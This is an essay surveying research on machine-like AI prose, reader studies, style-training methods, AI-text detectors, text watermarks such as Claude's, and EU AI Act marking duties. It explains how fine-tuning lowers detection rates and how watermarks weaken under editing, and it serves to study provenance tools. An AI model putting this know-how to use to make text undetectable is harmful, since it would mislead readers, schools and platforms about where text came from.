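Experiments with readers have had mixed results. According to *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), the few studies that tracked eye movements or physiological signals generally found that AI text took more effort to read. Yet in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants who compared pairs of human and AI texts judged the human text easier to read in only about 30 per cent of pairs. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), Miletić and Falk showed 20 experts passages from research papers and versions of them that GPT-3.5 had polished. The experts rated the polished versions more understandable and more exciting,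 though they expressed negative attitudes to language models.

One possible explanation is that newer models write more densely. GPT-3.5 predates the heavy use of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. In Clark and colleagues' comparison of essays, the Llama models and the non-reasoning Olmo models were closest to the students on several measures. The trend can also reverse. Clark and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, which covered each measure of difficulty separately for chats, coding and essays.

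Developers could also target ease of reading directly. Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, used a model of human eye movements to steer a language model towards easier or harder text. In an eye-tracking study of native and non-native English speakers, the steering had the intended effect on both reading times and how difficult people found the text. Most of the effect came from word choice.

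### Annoyance, one phrase at a time

A phrase can be clear and still irritate readers. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found that the frequency of "rather than" in research papers on language technology rose from 0.13 per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026. Two of the researchers then labelled each of 1,000 uses as annoying or legitimate, without knowing which papers the uses came from.

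The first annotator found 1.6 per cent of the 2019 uses and 11.5 per cent of the 2026 uses annoying. The second found none of the 2019 uses and 8.3 per cent of the 2026 uses annoying. Of 652 uses from 2026, 116 annoyed at least one annotator, but only 13 annoyed both.

Even if each use has only an 11.5 per cent chance of annoying a reader, a paper with six uses, the median for 2026, has a 52 per cent chance (1 − 0.885⁶) of annoying them at least once. Zamaraeva and colleagues estimate that about half of 2026 papers would annoy each annotator at least once, compared with at most about 1 per cent of 2019 papers.

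The annoying uses of "rather than" tended to disparage the rejected alternative, as in "meaningful signals rather than artifacts". Disavowals such as "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism", in which the writer declines to make a stronger claim, were also annoying. In a set that included papers written by GPT models, 52 per cent of disavowals annoyed the first annotator, compared with 9 per cent of other uses. The second annotator's figures were 21 and 5 per cent.

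Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that training on preferences between pairs of answers encourages disavowals such as "X, not Y". A disavowal can make a single answer look careful, but comparing two answers doesn't capture how a reader reacts to the eighth disavowal in a document. They also expect that a model penalised for one phrase would switch to another form of disavowal. There is some support for this. When GPT-6 Sol revised papers it had written from 2026 abstracts, "rather than" fell from 2.24 to 1.89 uses per 1,000 words, while "X, not Y" rose from 1.42 to 1.94. But direct swaps of one form for the other within a sentence were uncommon.

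### Experts, general readers and fine-tuned models

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) measured quality and detectability in the same texts. The researchers paid 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed content outline.

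The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning to train a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They split the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe each excerpt's content, and trained the model to write the excerpt from the description. They left the original passages that the writers and models would have to emulate out of the training data.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. In one task, participants chose the better-written excerpt. In another, they saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to its style.

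Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which divide the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. This squares the ordinary odds, which makes the preferences look larger than they are. For example, experts chose the fine-tuned model's style 74 per cent of the time, which gives odds of about 2.9 to 1 but an odds ratio of about 8. The table converts the ratios into percentages of choices.

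| Measure | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Experts choosing AI for quality | 27% | 58% |
| Experts choosing AI for style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers choosing AI for quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers choosing AI for style | 51% | 80% |
| AI texts flagged by Pangram | 97% | 3% |
| AI texts flagged by GPTZero | 91% | 0% |

Fine-tuning on human books made the text more popular and much harder to detect. Experts tended to like the prompted models' excerpts less when their Pangram scores were higher, but this link was much weaker after fine-tuning. The density of clichés accounted for only 16.4 per cent of the original link, and three measures of style together for 25.4 per cent, although the abstract attributes the reversal to the removal of quirks such as clichés. Most of the experts' dislike of detectable text therefore had other causes, and removing the clichés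 alone would probably not have changed their preference.

The general readers preferred the prompted models' writing to the experts', even though Pangram flagged nearly all of the models' text as AI-generated. People can therefore like text that software easily identifies. However, the general readers' agreement with one another on quality was close to chance (κ = 0.08), compared with 0.41 among the experts.

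The 10,920 judgements covered few texts. Each fine-tuned model contributed one excerpt, so the reversal is based on 30 AI texts, each compared with three human ones. The human writers were also imitating someone else, so their excerpts may not represent their best work. Everyone judged blind, so the experiment didn't test whether people would still prefer the AI excerpts if they knew the source.

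*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same pattern with 131 general readers, who preferred AI writing throughout. The study has the same design and the same number of expert writers and judges, so it is not an independent replication. In interviews, expert writers who learned that they had preferred AI text said this shook their confidence in their own taste.

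Chakrabarty and colleagues cite independent support from a *New York Times* quiz in which 54 per cent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) notes that an AI model had also selected the human passages, not all of which were especially good. FlowingData (2026), a website about data and statistics, objects that short, isolated passages do not require sustained coherence. The quiz supports the finding that general readers like ordinary AI prose, but not the finding that experts changed their minds after the models were fine-tuned.

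In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (2026), 15 avid readers compared human and machine translations of 15 recent novels. Here, by contrast, readers preferred the human version, choosing it in 19 of 30 excerpts and in 522 of 772 shorter chunks. They found it clearer and more immersive, but correctly identified the machine version 17 times out of 30, little better than guessing. They also tended to prefer whichever version they believed was human, so that belief may explain some of the preference.

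LLM judges were biased towards the machine versions of the same translations. Li and colleagues found a similar bias when judges compared machine-written sections of papers with expert-written ones. LLM judges can still detect when training has broken a model, as in the Antislop experiments, but they are much less reliable when both texts are competent.

### Is the style bad, or have readers seen too much of it?

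A rival view is that the style is adequate but readers tire of it through exposure. "Not just a course but a journey" might have seemed quite good the first time. A popular model writes for millions of people, so readers tire of its common phrases far faster than those of any one author.

The two views imply different results from suppressing today's phrases. If a construction is hard to process, removing it should help everyone, including people who have never used a chatbot, for as long as the replacement is easier to read. If exposure is the problem, newcomers should notice little improvement, and regular users should benefit only until the replacement becomes just as common. In that case, developers would do better to make models vary their wording than to ban particular phrases.

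Clark and colleagues suggest that unusual constructions may become easier to process as people read more AI text and get used to them. The same exposure could also make these constructions more annoying, so a reader could come to understand "calendar it" instantly but dislike it more each time.

Some evidence fits the exposure view. Juzek and Ward's participants disliked an early "delve", probably because some of them associated it with ChatGPT. In Roongta and colleagues' everyday tasks, the typical model used "delve", "tapestry" and "hope this email finds you" no more often than people had before ChatGPT. People still complain of slop, as they would if new habits had replaced the old ones, but also if the newer habits were worse.

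The annotations of "rather than" allow a more direct check of whether readers are simply tired of the phrase. The first annotator found 11.5 per cent of the 2026 uses annoying in the main sample and 17.9 per cent in a later one, and Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect growing sensitivity. The second annotator's rate fell from 8.3 to 5 per cent. More importantly, the annotators read the 2019 and 2026 uses mixed together. If they were only tired of the phrase, the 2019 uses should have annoyed them almost as much, but they hardly ever did. The way writers and models use the phrase must also matter, unless the surrounding sentences made the annotators suspect AI.

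In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), readers who rated their own AI skills more highly were more tolerant after learning that a writer had used AI. That result concerns their opinion of the writer, though, and is weak evidence of how they react to stock phrases.

The gap between experts and general readers doesn't settle the question either. Experts may dislike prompted AI prose because they have read more of it, or because they were trained to notice its faults. None of these studies ran an experiment that could separate the two explanations, such as giving the same texts to frequent and infrequent chatbot users, testing both comprehension and annoyance, and repeating the test after weeks of further reading.

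### Which training methods have human readers tested?

The table covers the main methods discussed so far. It distinguishes whether anyone tested the text from which question people or models answered about it.

| Method | Who judged | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood training against repetition | Crowdworkers | Which continuation was more natural |
| TextGAIL's retrained classifier | Crowdworkers | Which short text they preferred |
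| DPO on casual answers | Mostly school students | Which answer seemed more human |
| Selection by an edit-trained reward model | Nine experienced writers | Which revision was best |
| Fine-tuning on an author's books | 28 experts and 516 general readers, blind | Quality and style |
| RL-XAR's expert-based rubrics | The researchers, blind | Trained or untrained model |
| FTPO against listed phrases | LLM judge | Writing quality |
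| VARL | LLM judge | Whether a story beat a human one |
| Dynalize's changing penalties | LLM judges | Stories and counselling |
| Distribution Fine Tuning | LLM judges | Model text or human text |

Boggia's adapter for reducing "not X but Y" has had neither kind of test. The methods aimed most directly at today's stock phrases therefore have the least evidence from readers. Fine-tuning on books has the strongest evidence from readers, but it changes everything about a text at once.

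Two smaller projects also tried blind tests. In one, *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), five readers compared scripts written with and without a library of skills learned from novels. They chose the scripts written with the library in 49 of 75 judgements. Two of the five readers co-wrote the paper.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested stories written with and without measures against repeated character names. Three annotators, one of them an author, chose which story was more creative, which they would rather read and which had more natural names. The only significant result was on reading preference, where stories that had gone through a multi-agent reviewer won 8 of 9 decided comparisons. Three questions for each of three comparisons gave nine results, so one significant result could easily be chance.

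A test that shows each reader only one pair of texts would miss much of any benefit, because the reader can't tell that the model gives the same name to hundreds of other characters. To measure how tired people get of this repetition, researchers would have to give each person many texts from the same model, as regular users already see, and ask for their opinion again at the end.

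## Does less machine-like text defeat detectors and watermarks?

An AI-text detector compares a text's style with the styles of people and known models. A watermark detector ignores style and checks whether the words fit a secret key the software used to choose them. Training a model to write more like a person can therefore remove the evidence an AI-text detector uses, but it does not remove a watermark added during generation. A text carries a watermark only if whoever runs the model adds one.

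### How detectors recognise machine text

Many detectors are trained classifiers. To build one, developers take an existing language model and replace its last stage, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs the probability that a machine wrote a given text. They then train the modified model on texts labelled as human-written or machine-written. Some of the patterns it learns, such as sentence rhythm, reflect authorship, but others may only reflect how the texts were collected.

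Probability-based detectors, such as Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, need no labelled examples. They measure the surprise of each token, usually as the negative logarithm of its probability under a language model. A token with a probability of 8 per cent has a surprise of 2.5, and one with a probability of 0.01 per cent has a surprise of 9.2. People choose surprising words more often than assistants do, so human text tends to have a higher average surprise. Some subjects are more predictable than others, so these detectors compare a text's surprise with the amount expected from a model's predictions for that passage.

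Much of what both approaches detect comes from post-training. In Anand and colleagues' experiment, Pangram flagged nearly all of the aligned models' continuations but less than a tenth of the base models'. Juzek and Ward found that the chat version of Llama 2 predicted ChatGPT's abstracts better than human ones, but the base version did not. If further training replaces the assistant's habits with those of human authors, the text no longer contains the patterns a classifier learned, and a probability-based detector scores more of its words as unlikely.

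Researchers have repeatedly found that further training or automatic rewriting can lower detection rates, sometimes almost to zero.

### Does removing phrases lower detection?

The methods that most clearly affected detection changed far more than stock phrases. Fine-tuning on an author's books changed the model's vocabulary, syntax and subject matter together, and Pangram then flagged 3 per cent of excerpts. Distribution Fine Tuning was also meant to shift the model's writing as a whole, and Pangram labelled its sampled outputs human.

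Nobody appears to have measured how phrase suppression alone affects detection. Paech and colleagues reported how many listed patterns disappeared and how an LLM judge rated the stories. Boggia and Kannike counted constructions. Measuring the effect on detection would require running the same detectors on a model's answers to the same prompts before and after phrase training, with the answers matched for length.

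Removing penalised phrases will probably have only a modest effect on the detection of long texts. Suppose a classifier adds up its evidence as log odds and gives a page a score of 5, or a 99.3 per cent probability of machine authorship. If the penalised phrases contribute 1 point, removing them lowers the probability only to 98.2 per cent. If they contribute 4 points, as they might in a short advertisement full of slogans, it falls to 73 per cent. A probability-based detector averages a surprise score over every token, so replacing a few phrases changes its result very little. If ten words in a 500-token passage each score 3 higher, the average rises by only 0.06.

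These examples assume that training changes only the listed phrases. But direct preference optimisation (DPO) reduced the variety of Gemma's vocabulary by a quarter, which might make its text easier to detect. A lower slop count is therefore not evidence of a lower detection rate.

### How detectors adapt

A detector company can respond to a new model by adding the model's output to its detector's training data. This works as long as the model's text still differs from human text. For example, about 8 per cent of outputs from Distribution Fine Tuning contained stray characters from other writing systems, compared with 0.1 per cent of human texts. Given equal numbers of human and model texts, a classifier that learned this difference would put the chance that a text with such characters was human at about 1 per cent. It would need another difference to detect the other 92 per cent of outputs.

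Retraining has a mathematical limit. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, the best possible accuracy is

1/2 + D/2

where D is the total variation distance between the two distributions, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. A distance of 0.9 allows 95 per cent accuracy, and a distance of 0.1 allows only 55 per cent. If a model's writing matched human writing exactly, no detector could do better than guessing from the text alone. None of the training methods has come close to such a match, and small differences add up over long texts, so the limit matters most for short ones.

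A company also needs samples to learn from. It can easily generate text with a public chatbot, but it may never see the output of a privately fine-tuned version. Detectors therefore have to work on text from unfamiliar models, and trained classifiers can be poor at this. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) compared several types of detector on two public collections, COLING and RAID. The table shows the percentage of machine texts each detector caught when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 5 per cent of human texts. The first column of figures covers texts from the same sources as the training data for the researchers' own detectors, and the other two cover texts from different sources.

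| Detector | Familiar texts | Unfamiliar, COLING | Unfamiliar, RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier (Gemma 2 2B) | 98.9 | 53.2 | 74.9 |
| Counts of grammar, punctuation and similar features | 36.2 | 33.6 | 43.6 |
| Binoculars | 56.0 | 59.9 | 79.1 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 56.2 | 58.5 | 75.1 |
| Auditable detector | 81.4 | 89.2 | 84.4 |

The trained classifier detected almost all of the familiar texts but only about half of the unfamiliar COLING texts. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which were not trained on COLING, did slightly better on the COLING texts.

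The auditable detector in the last row uses sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into thousands of features. Another language model briefly describes each feature based on texts that activate it. The researchers then check whether the description predicts how strongly other texts activate the feature, and discard the feature if it doesn't. A simple classifier adds up the remaining features, so a user can see which ones contributed most to a verdict.

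Dugan and colleagues present the method as a way to convert an existing detector into a readable one, but when they did so, the readable version had the same weakness as the original and caught only 49 per cent of the unfamiliar COLING texts. The 89 per cent came from a version built on ordinary Gemma, which had not been trained as a detector. One possible reason is that general features of language carry over to new models better than the shortcuts a classifier learns from one collection.

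The RAID texts in this comparison included no deliberate attempts at evasion, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on a model trained to write like a person. The method could still make such a model's remaining habits easier to find. The descriptions could help a developer improve the model's prose or a detector company recognise it.

Detectors that work well in one setting can fail in another. In a test on academic peer reviews, Dugan and colleagues set thresholds at which detectors wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human reviews. Fast-DetectGPT caught 85 per cent of reviews by Llama 3.1 70B but only 11 per cent of those by GPT-4o. Detectors trained on such reviews, including the simple one that counts features of grammar and punctuation, caught essentially all the reviews by both models. A journal that knows what kind of text to expect can therefore do much better with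 a detector trained on that kind of text.

If a model has polished a human essay, a detector with only two labels still has to classify it as "human" or "AI". Some commercial detectors now have a third label for edited text, which describes such essays better. But someone has to decide how much editing counts, and a model that writes like a person may leave few traces of its edits.

### Experienced readers and false accusations

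People who often use chatbots can be very good at recognising their output. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer had five such people label 300 non-fiction articles. The majority verdict was wrong on only one, even though some of the machine-written articles had been paraphrased or altered to seem human. The annotators relied heavily on AI vocabulary, but also considered formality, originality and clarity, which a phrase list doesn't cover.

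Wide reading alone doesn't seem to confer this skill. The avid readers who compared translated novels did little better than guessing at picking out the machine version. Their task was different, though, because both versions had the same human author's plot and ideas, which left fewer possible clues. It is also unclear how well Russell and colleagues' annotators would detect text from a model fine-tuned on an author's books, since they had never had a chance to learn the patterns in its writing.

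Both people and software make mistakes when they try to identify AI-written text, and those mistakes harm writers who have done nothing wrong. According to Dugan and colleagues, institutions use detectors on student essays, peer reviews and job applications, and the writer often cannot inspect or contest the result.

Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written, using a detector set to flag 5 per cent of human essays. It will wrongly flag 45 of the 900 human essays. If it also catches 53 per cent of the machine-written essays, as the trained classifier did on unfamiliar COLING texts, nearly half of the 98 flagged essays will be human-written. If it catches 89 per cent, as the auditable detector did, about a third of the flagged essays will be human-written.

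As style training makes machine and human writing overlap more, universities that insist on catching the same share of machine text will have to falsely flag more people. Those whose prose already resembles an assistant's are most at risk, including people who often use words like "delve". An auditable detector could show an accused student which features of their writing counted against them, but those features wouldn't prove who wrote the text, since a person's writing can have all of them.

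### What a secret key adds

A watermark avoids this overlap because it doesn't depend on how people write. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a simple version:

1. Before each new token, the software uses the previous token to set a random number generator. A secret key can make the result impossible for others to reproduce.
2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
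3. The software adds a constant, δ, to the logit of every green token and then samples as usual.

If δ is 2, the odds of a green token rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely and only "grey" is green, the probability of "grey" rises from 50 to 88 per cent. The effect is small where only one word makes sense. If "Obama" has a 99 per cent chance of following "Barack", that chance falls only to 93 per cent even if "Obama" is red and every alternative is green.

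To check a text, the detector recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. If the lists are of equal size, about half the tokens in a text written without the key should be green. The test measures how far the count is from half, in standard deviations:

z = (green tokens − T/2) / (√T / 2)

where T is the total number of tokens. For 400 tokens, the expected number is 200 and the standard deviation is 10. If the detector finds 250 green tokens, z is (250 − 200) / 10, or 5. Chance alone would produce such a result about once in 3.5 million texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which about 3 in 100,000 human texts would exceed. Among the 900 human essays in the university example, the expected number of false alarms would be about 0.03, compared with 45 for the style detector.

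The test is weaker on short texts. A 100-token passage with the same proportion of green tokens, 62.5 per cent, would have a z of only 2.5, and the passage would need 256 tokens to reach 4. Heavy editing also lowers z. If someone rewrote half of the 400-token text without the key, the untouched half would contain about 125 green tokens and the new half about 100. The total of 225 would again give a z of 2.5.

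A stronger watermark can be detected in less text. With δ at 2, 98.4 per cent of 200-token passages from a small model passed the threshold of 4. Most of the misses were passages with few plausible choices for the next word, often because the model was reproducing memorised text. Repetition can cause false alarms, since a phrase that happens to be green counts again every time it appears. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence only once.

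### Claude's watermark

The green list changes the model's word frequencies, at least slightly, in every context. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026) describes a method that changes only the source of randomness. Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Normally, the choice between "overcast" and "grey" depends on an arbitrary random number, but with the watermark it depends on the key and the preceding few words.

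SynthID-Text chooses words through a tournament. In a simplified one-round version, the software draws two candidates from the model's probabilities and uses the key and the preceding words to give each a score of 0 or 1. The candidate with the higher score wins, and ties are broken at random. If "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 50 per cent and only "grey" scores 1, "grey" loses only when both draws are "overcast", so its probability rises to 75 per cent. After other words the scores may be reversed, so across many contexts each word still appears about half the time.

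Someone with the key can check whether high-scoring words win more often than they would by chance. A reader sees only an ordinary mixture of "overcast" and "grey". When one word is almost certain, both candidates are usually that word, so the key doesn't affect the choice. Anthropic's example is "Mathematica" after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". The watermark is therefore sparse in factual text and most computer code.

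Anthropic says its internal tests found that watermarking had no effect on content, creativity or readability. It also cites Google DeepMind's comparison of Gemini users' ratings, which found no significant difference between watermarked and ordinary answers, and a controlled study in which people saw no difference in quality. However, *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) cites earlier research in which other watermarking methods made models less useful or worse at following instructions.

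### Why style training leaves the watermark in place

A watermark like Claude's acts after the model has calculated how likely each possible next word is. Style training changes those probabilities, and the watermark's key then influences which word is chosen. A model trained to avoid "not X but Y" would still make hundreds of small word choices in a long essay, and each could carry part of the watermark. Raschka, a machine-learning writer, notes that the technique doesn't require retraining the model. By the same logic, Anthropic can keep using it when it does retrain the model.

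However, style training can make the watermark stronger or weaker. In the earlier Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) example, training changed the probabilities of "whispered", "said" and "replied" from 57, 35 and 8 per cent to 6, 77 and 17 per cent. In a one-round tournament, the key can affect the result only if the two candidates differ. They would differ 54 per cent of the time before training and 38 per cent afterwards, because "said" had become so likely. Training that makes a model's vocabulary more varied would have the opposite effect. None of the style-training experiments measured this, but the example shows why a company should retest its watermark after changing a model's style.

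Desyatirikov distinguishes watermarks added during sampling from watermarks that a model learns to produce through its weights. Further training changes the weights, so it might also weaken a learned watermark.

Open models, which anyone can download, leave the larger gap. Most experiments on reducing slop used such models, including Qwen, Gemma and Llama. Whoever runs one controls the sampling software and can leave out a watermark. If the model's style also becomes hard to recognise, its text may carry no evidence of its origin.

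### Who can check for the mark?

Most readers can't check a text for Claude's watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a detector in private preview for organisations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and for some businesses with their own legal duties. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, explains why AI companies tightly control their detectors and keys.

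Desyatirikov tried to find Claude's watermark without the key. The published test asks a model to copy a context and then choose one of four words. A watermark should make the preferred word depend consistently on the context. The test found no sign of a watermark in Claude Fable 5.1 in any of ten initial versions, although Anthropic says the model is watermarked.

A redesigned test worked better. The probability of Fable's preferred word varied by 0.57 between contexts, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models that Anthropic listed as unwatermarked at the time. But Fable refused 44 per cent of the requests, more often in some contexts than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An unwatermarked Qwen model also varied by 0.59 under similar conditions. After Anthropic added the watermark to the other two Claude models, one of them varied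 much as Fable had, without refusing any requests. A watermark is therefore the most likely explanation, but outsiders still can't confirm it the way someone with the key could.

Even a correct detection doesn't establish who wrote the text. Anthropic warns that the mark doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it, and that a translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chose every word. A student who wrote an essay in Portuguese and had Claude translate it could therefore face an accusation based on an accurate test. The absence of a mark proves even less, because the text may be too short, heavily rewritten or produced by another company's model, whose watermark would use a different key.

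### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act now requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to mark their systems' output in a way that software can read and to make it detectable as generated or altered by AI. Their methods must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with one another as far as is technically feasible.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*. Anthropic has extended its text watermark to older models, including Claude Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5, though for some of them the watermark is not reliable under every setting. In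 August, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reported that OpenAI's watermarking was still mainly for images and audio.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out one way to comply. The code is voluntary, but providers that don't sign it must show that their own methods are adequate. According to the Commission, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

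For ordinary text, the code has four main requirements:

- Signatories must add an imperceptible watermark to text longer than 200 tokens, even though the result may be less reliable than in very long text.
- They must provide a free means of detection, with a limited exception that lets small providers charge heavy users. They may restrict a text-watermark detector to verified experts while it could still give misleading results.
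- By 2 February 2027, they must make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a public signal that shows which detector to use.
- They must not offer or advertise tools whose purpose is to circumvent the marks.

The code makes detection by style, which it calls "forensic" detection, optional because such methods were "not deemed mature enough" to meet the legal standard. A provider therefore can't satisfy the code by leaving its model with a recognisable style. Article 50(2) doesn't require it to keep one either, so the provider may train away all of the model's characteristic phrasing as long as the output carries an adequate mark.

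The law also leaves gaps. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2026), Article 50 applies to open-source AI systems but not to a model released on its own. The Commission only encourages developers of such models to build in a mark. A company that turns one into a public chatbot in the EU would have to mark the chatbot's output, but someone who runs the model at home might produce unmarked text.

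Some outputs are exempt, including source code and very short text. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the guidelines also exempt AI translations and standard editing that doesn't change the meaning. Anthropic still marks Claude's translations.

A machine-readable mark is also different from a label that readers can see. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The guidelines exclude purely personal use, such as students' homework, from the duties on users, although schools can have their own rules.

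### Does better prose undermine provenance?

Critics of style training can argue that it removes a useful sign that a text is machine-written. Readers can notice an assistant's habits without a key, permission or special software, and one style detector can cover many companies' models. Online platforms already depend on such evidence. Axios reports that Substack has built in Pangram's detector and that LinkedIn is testing a button for readers to report posts that seem like AI slop. If models lose their recognisable style before watermark detectors are widely available, readers will be worse informed in the meantime.

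But verbal habits were never a reliable sign of AI text. People use "not X but Y" too, base models lack much of the assistant style, and a writer can remove an obvious phrase by hand. The habits also change even when no one is trying to hide them. In Roongta and colleagues' everyday tasks, the typical model no longer used "delve" more often than people had before ChatGPT. A teacher who relied on that word would have missed text from newer models and might have accused a student who had used it for years.

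A detector that catches nearly all aligned text, as Pangram did, is useful to an editor sorting submissions, even if it is too unreliable to decide a disciplinary case. Style training therefore has a drawback where no watermark exists. Keeping the prose bad would be a poor solution, because every honest user would have to put up with it, while anyone determined to hide the source could fine-tune an open model. It would be better for developers to add a dependable mark when they remove the visible habits.

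Intent helps distinguish legitimate projects. A developer who trains on readers' preferences and checks whether the text is clearer is trying to improve it. One who uses a particular commercial detector as the reward and advertises the result as undetectable is trying to conceal its source. Many projects fall between these two cases. Distribution Fine Tuning aims to match human writing and uses a Pangram result as evidence of success, but that doesn't show a wish to deceive. A model's users may also have intentions that its developer didn't share.

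Disclosure is easier to check. If a publisher fine-tunes a model on an author's books with permission and tells readers that AI wrote the new chapters, nobody is deceived about the source, however human the prose sounds. But disclosure depends on whoever publishes the text, and people with something to hide are the least likely to disclose it.

A watermark doesn't depend on the user's honesty, but it has the weaknesses described above, and readers can't check for it without access to the detector. It also can't show whether a use is acceptable. A student may submit watermarked homework in breach of a school's rules, while a novelist may use an unmarked open model and disclose this on the cover. Developers of closed models can meet most of the provenance objection by keeping a tested watermark and giving more people access to its detector. Developers of open models can't guarantee that a watermark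 will remain, so making prose less recognisable is a more serious trade-off for them.
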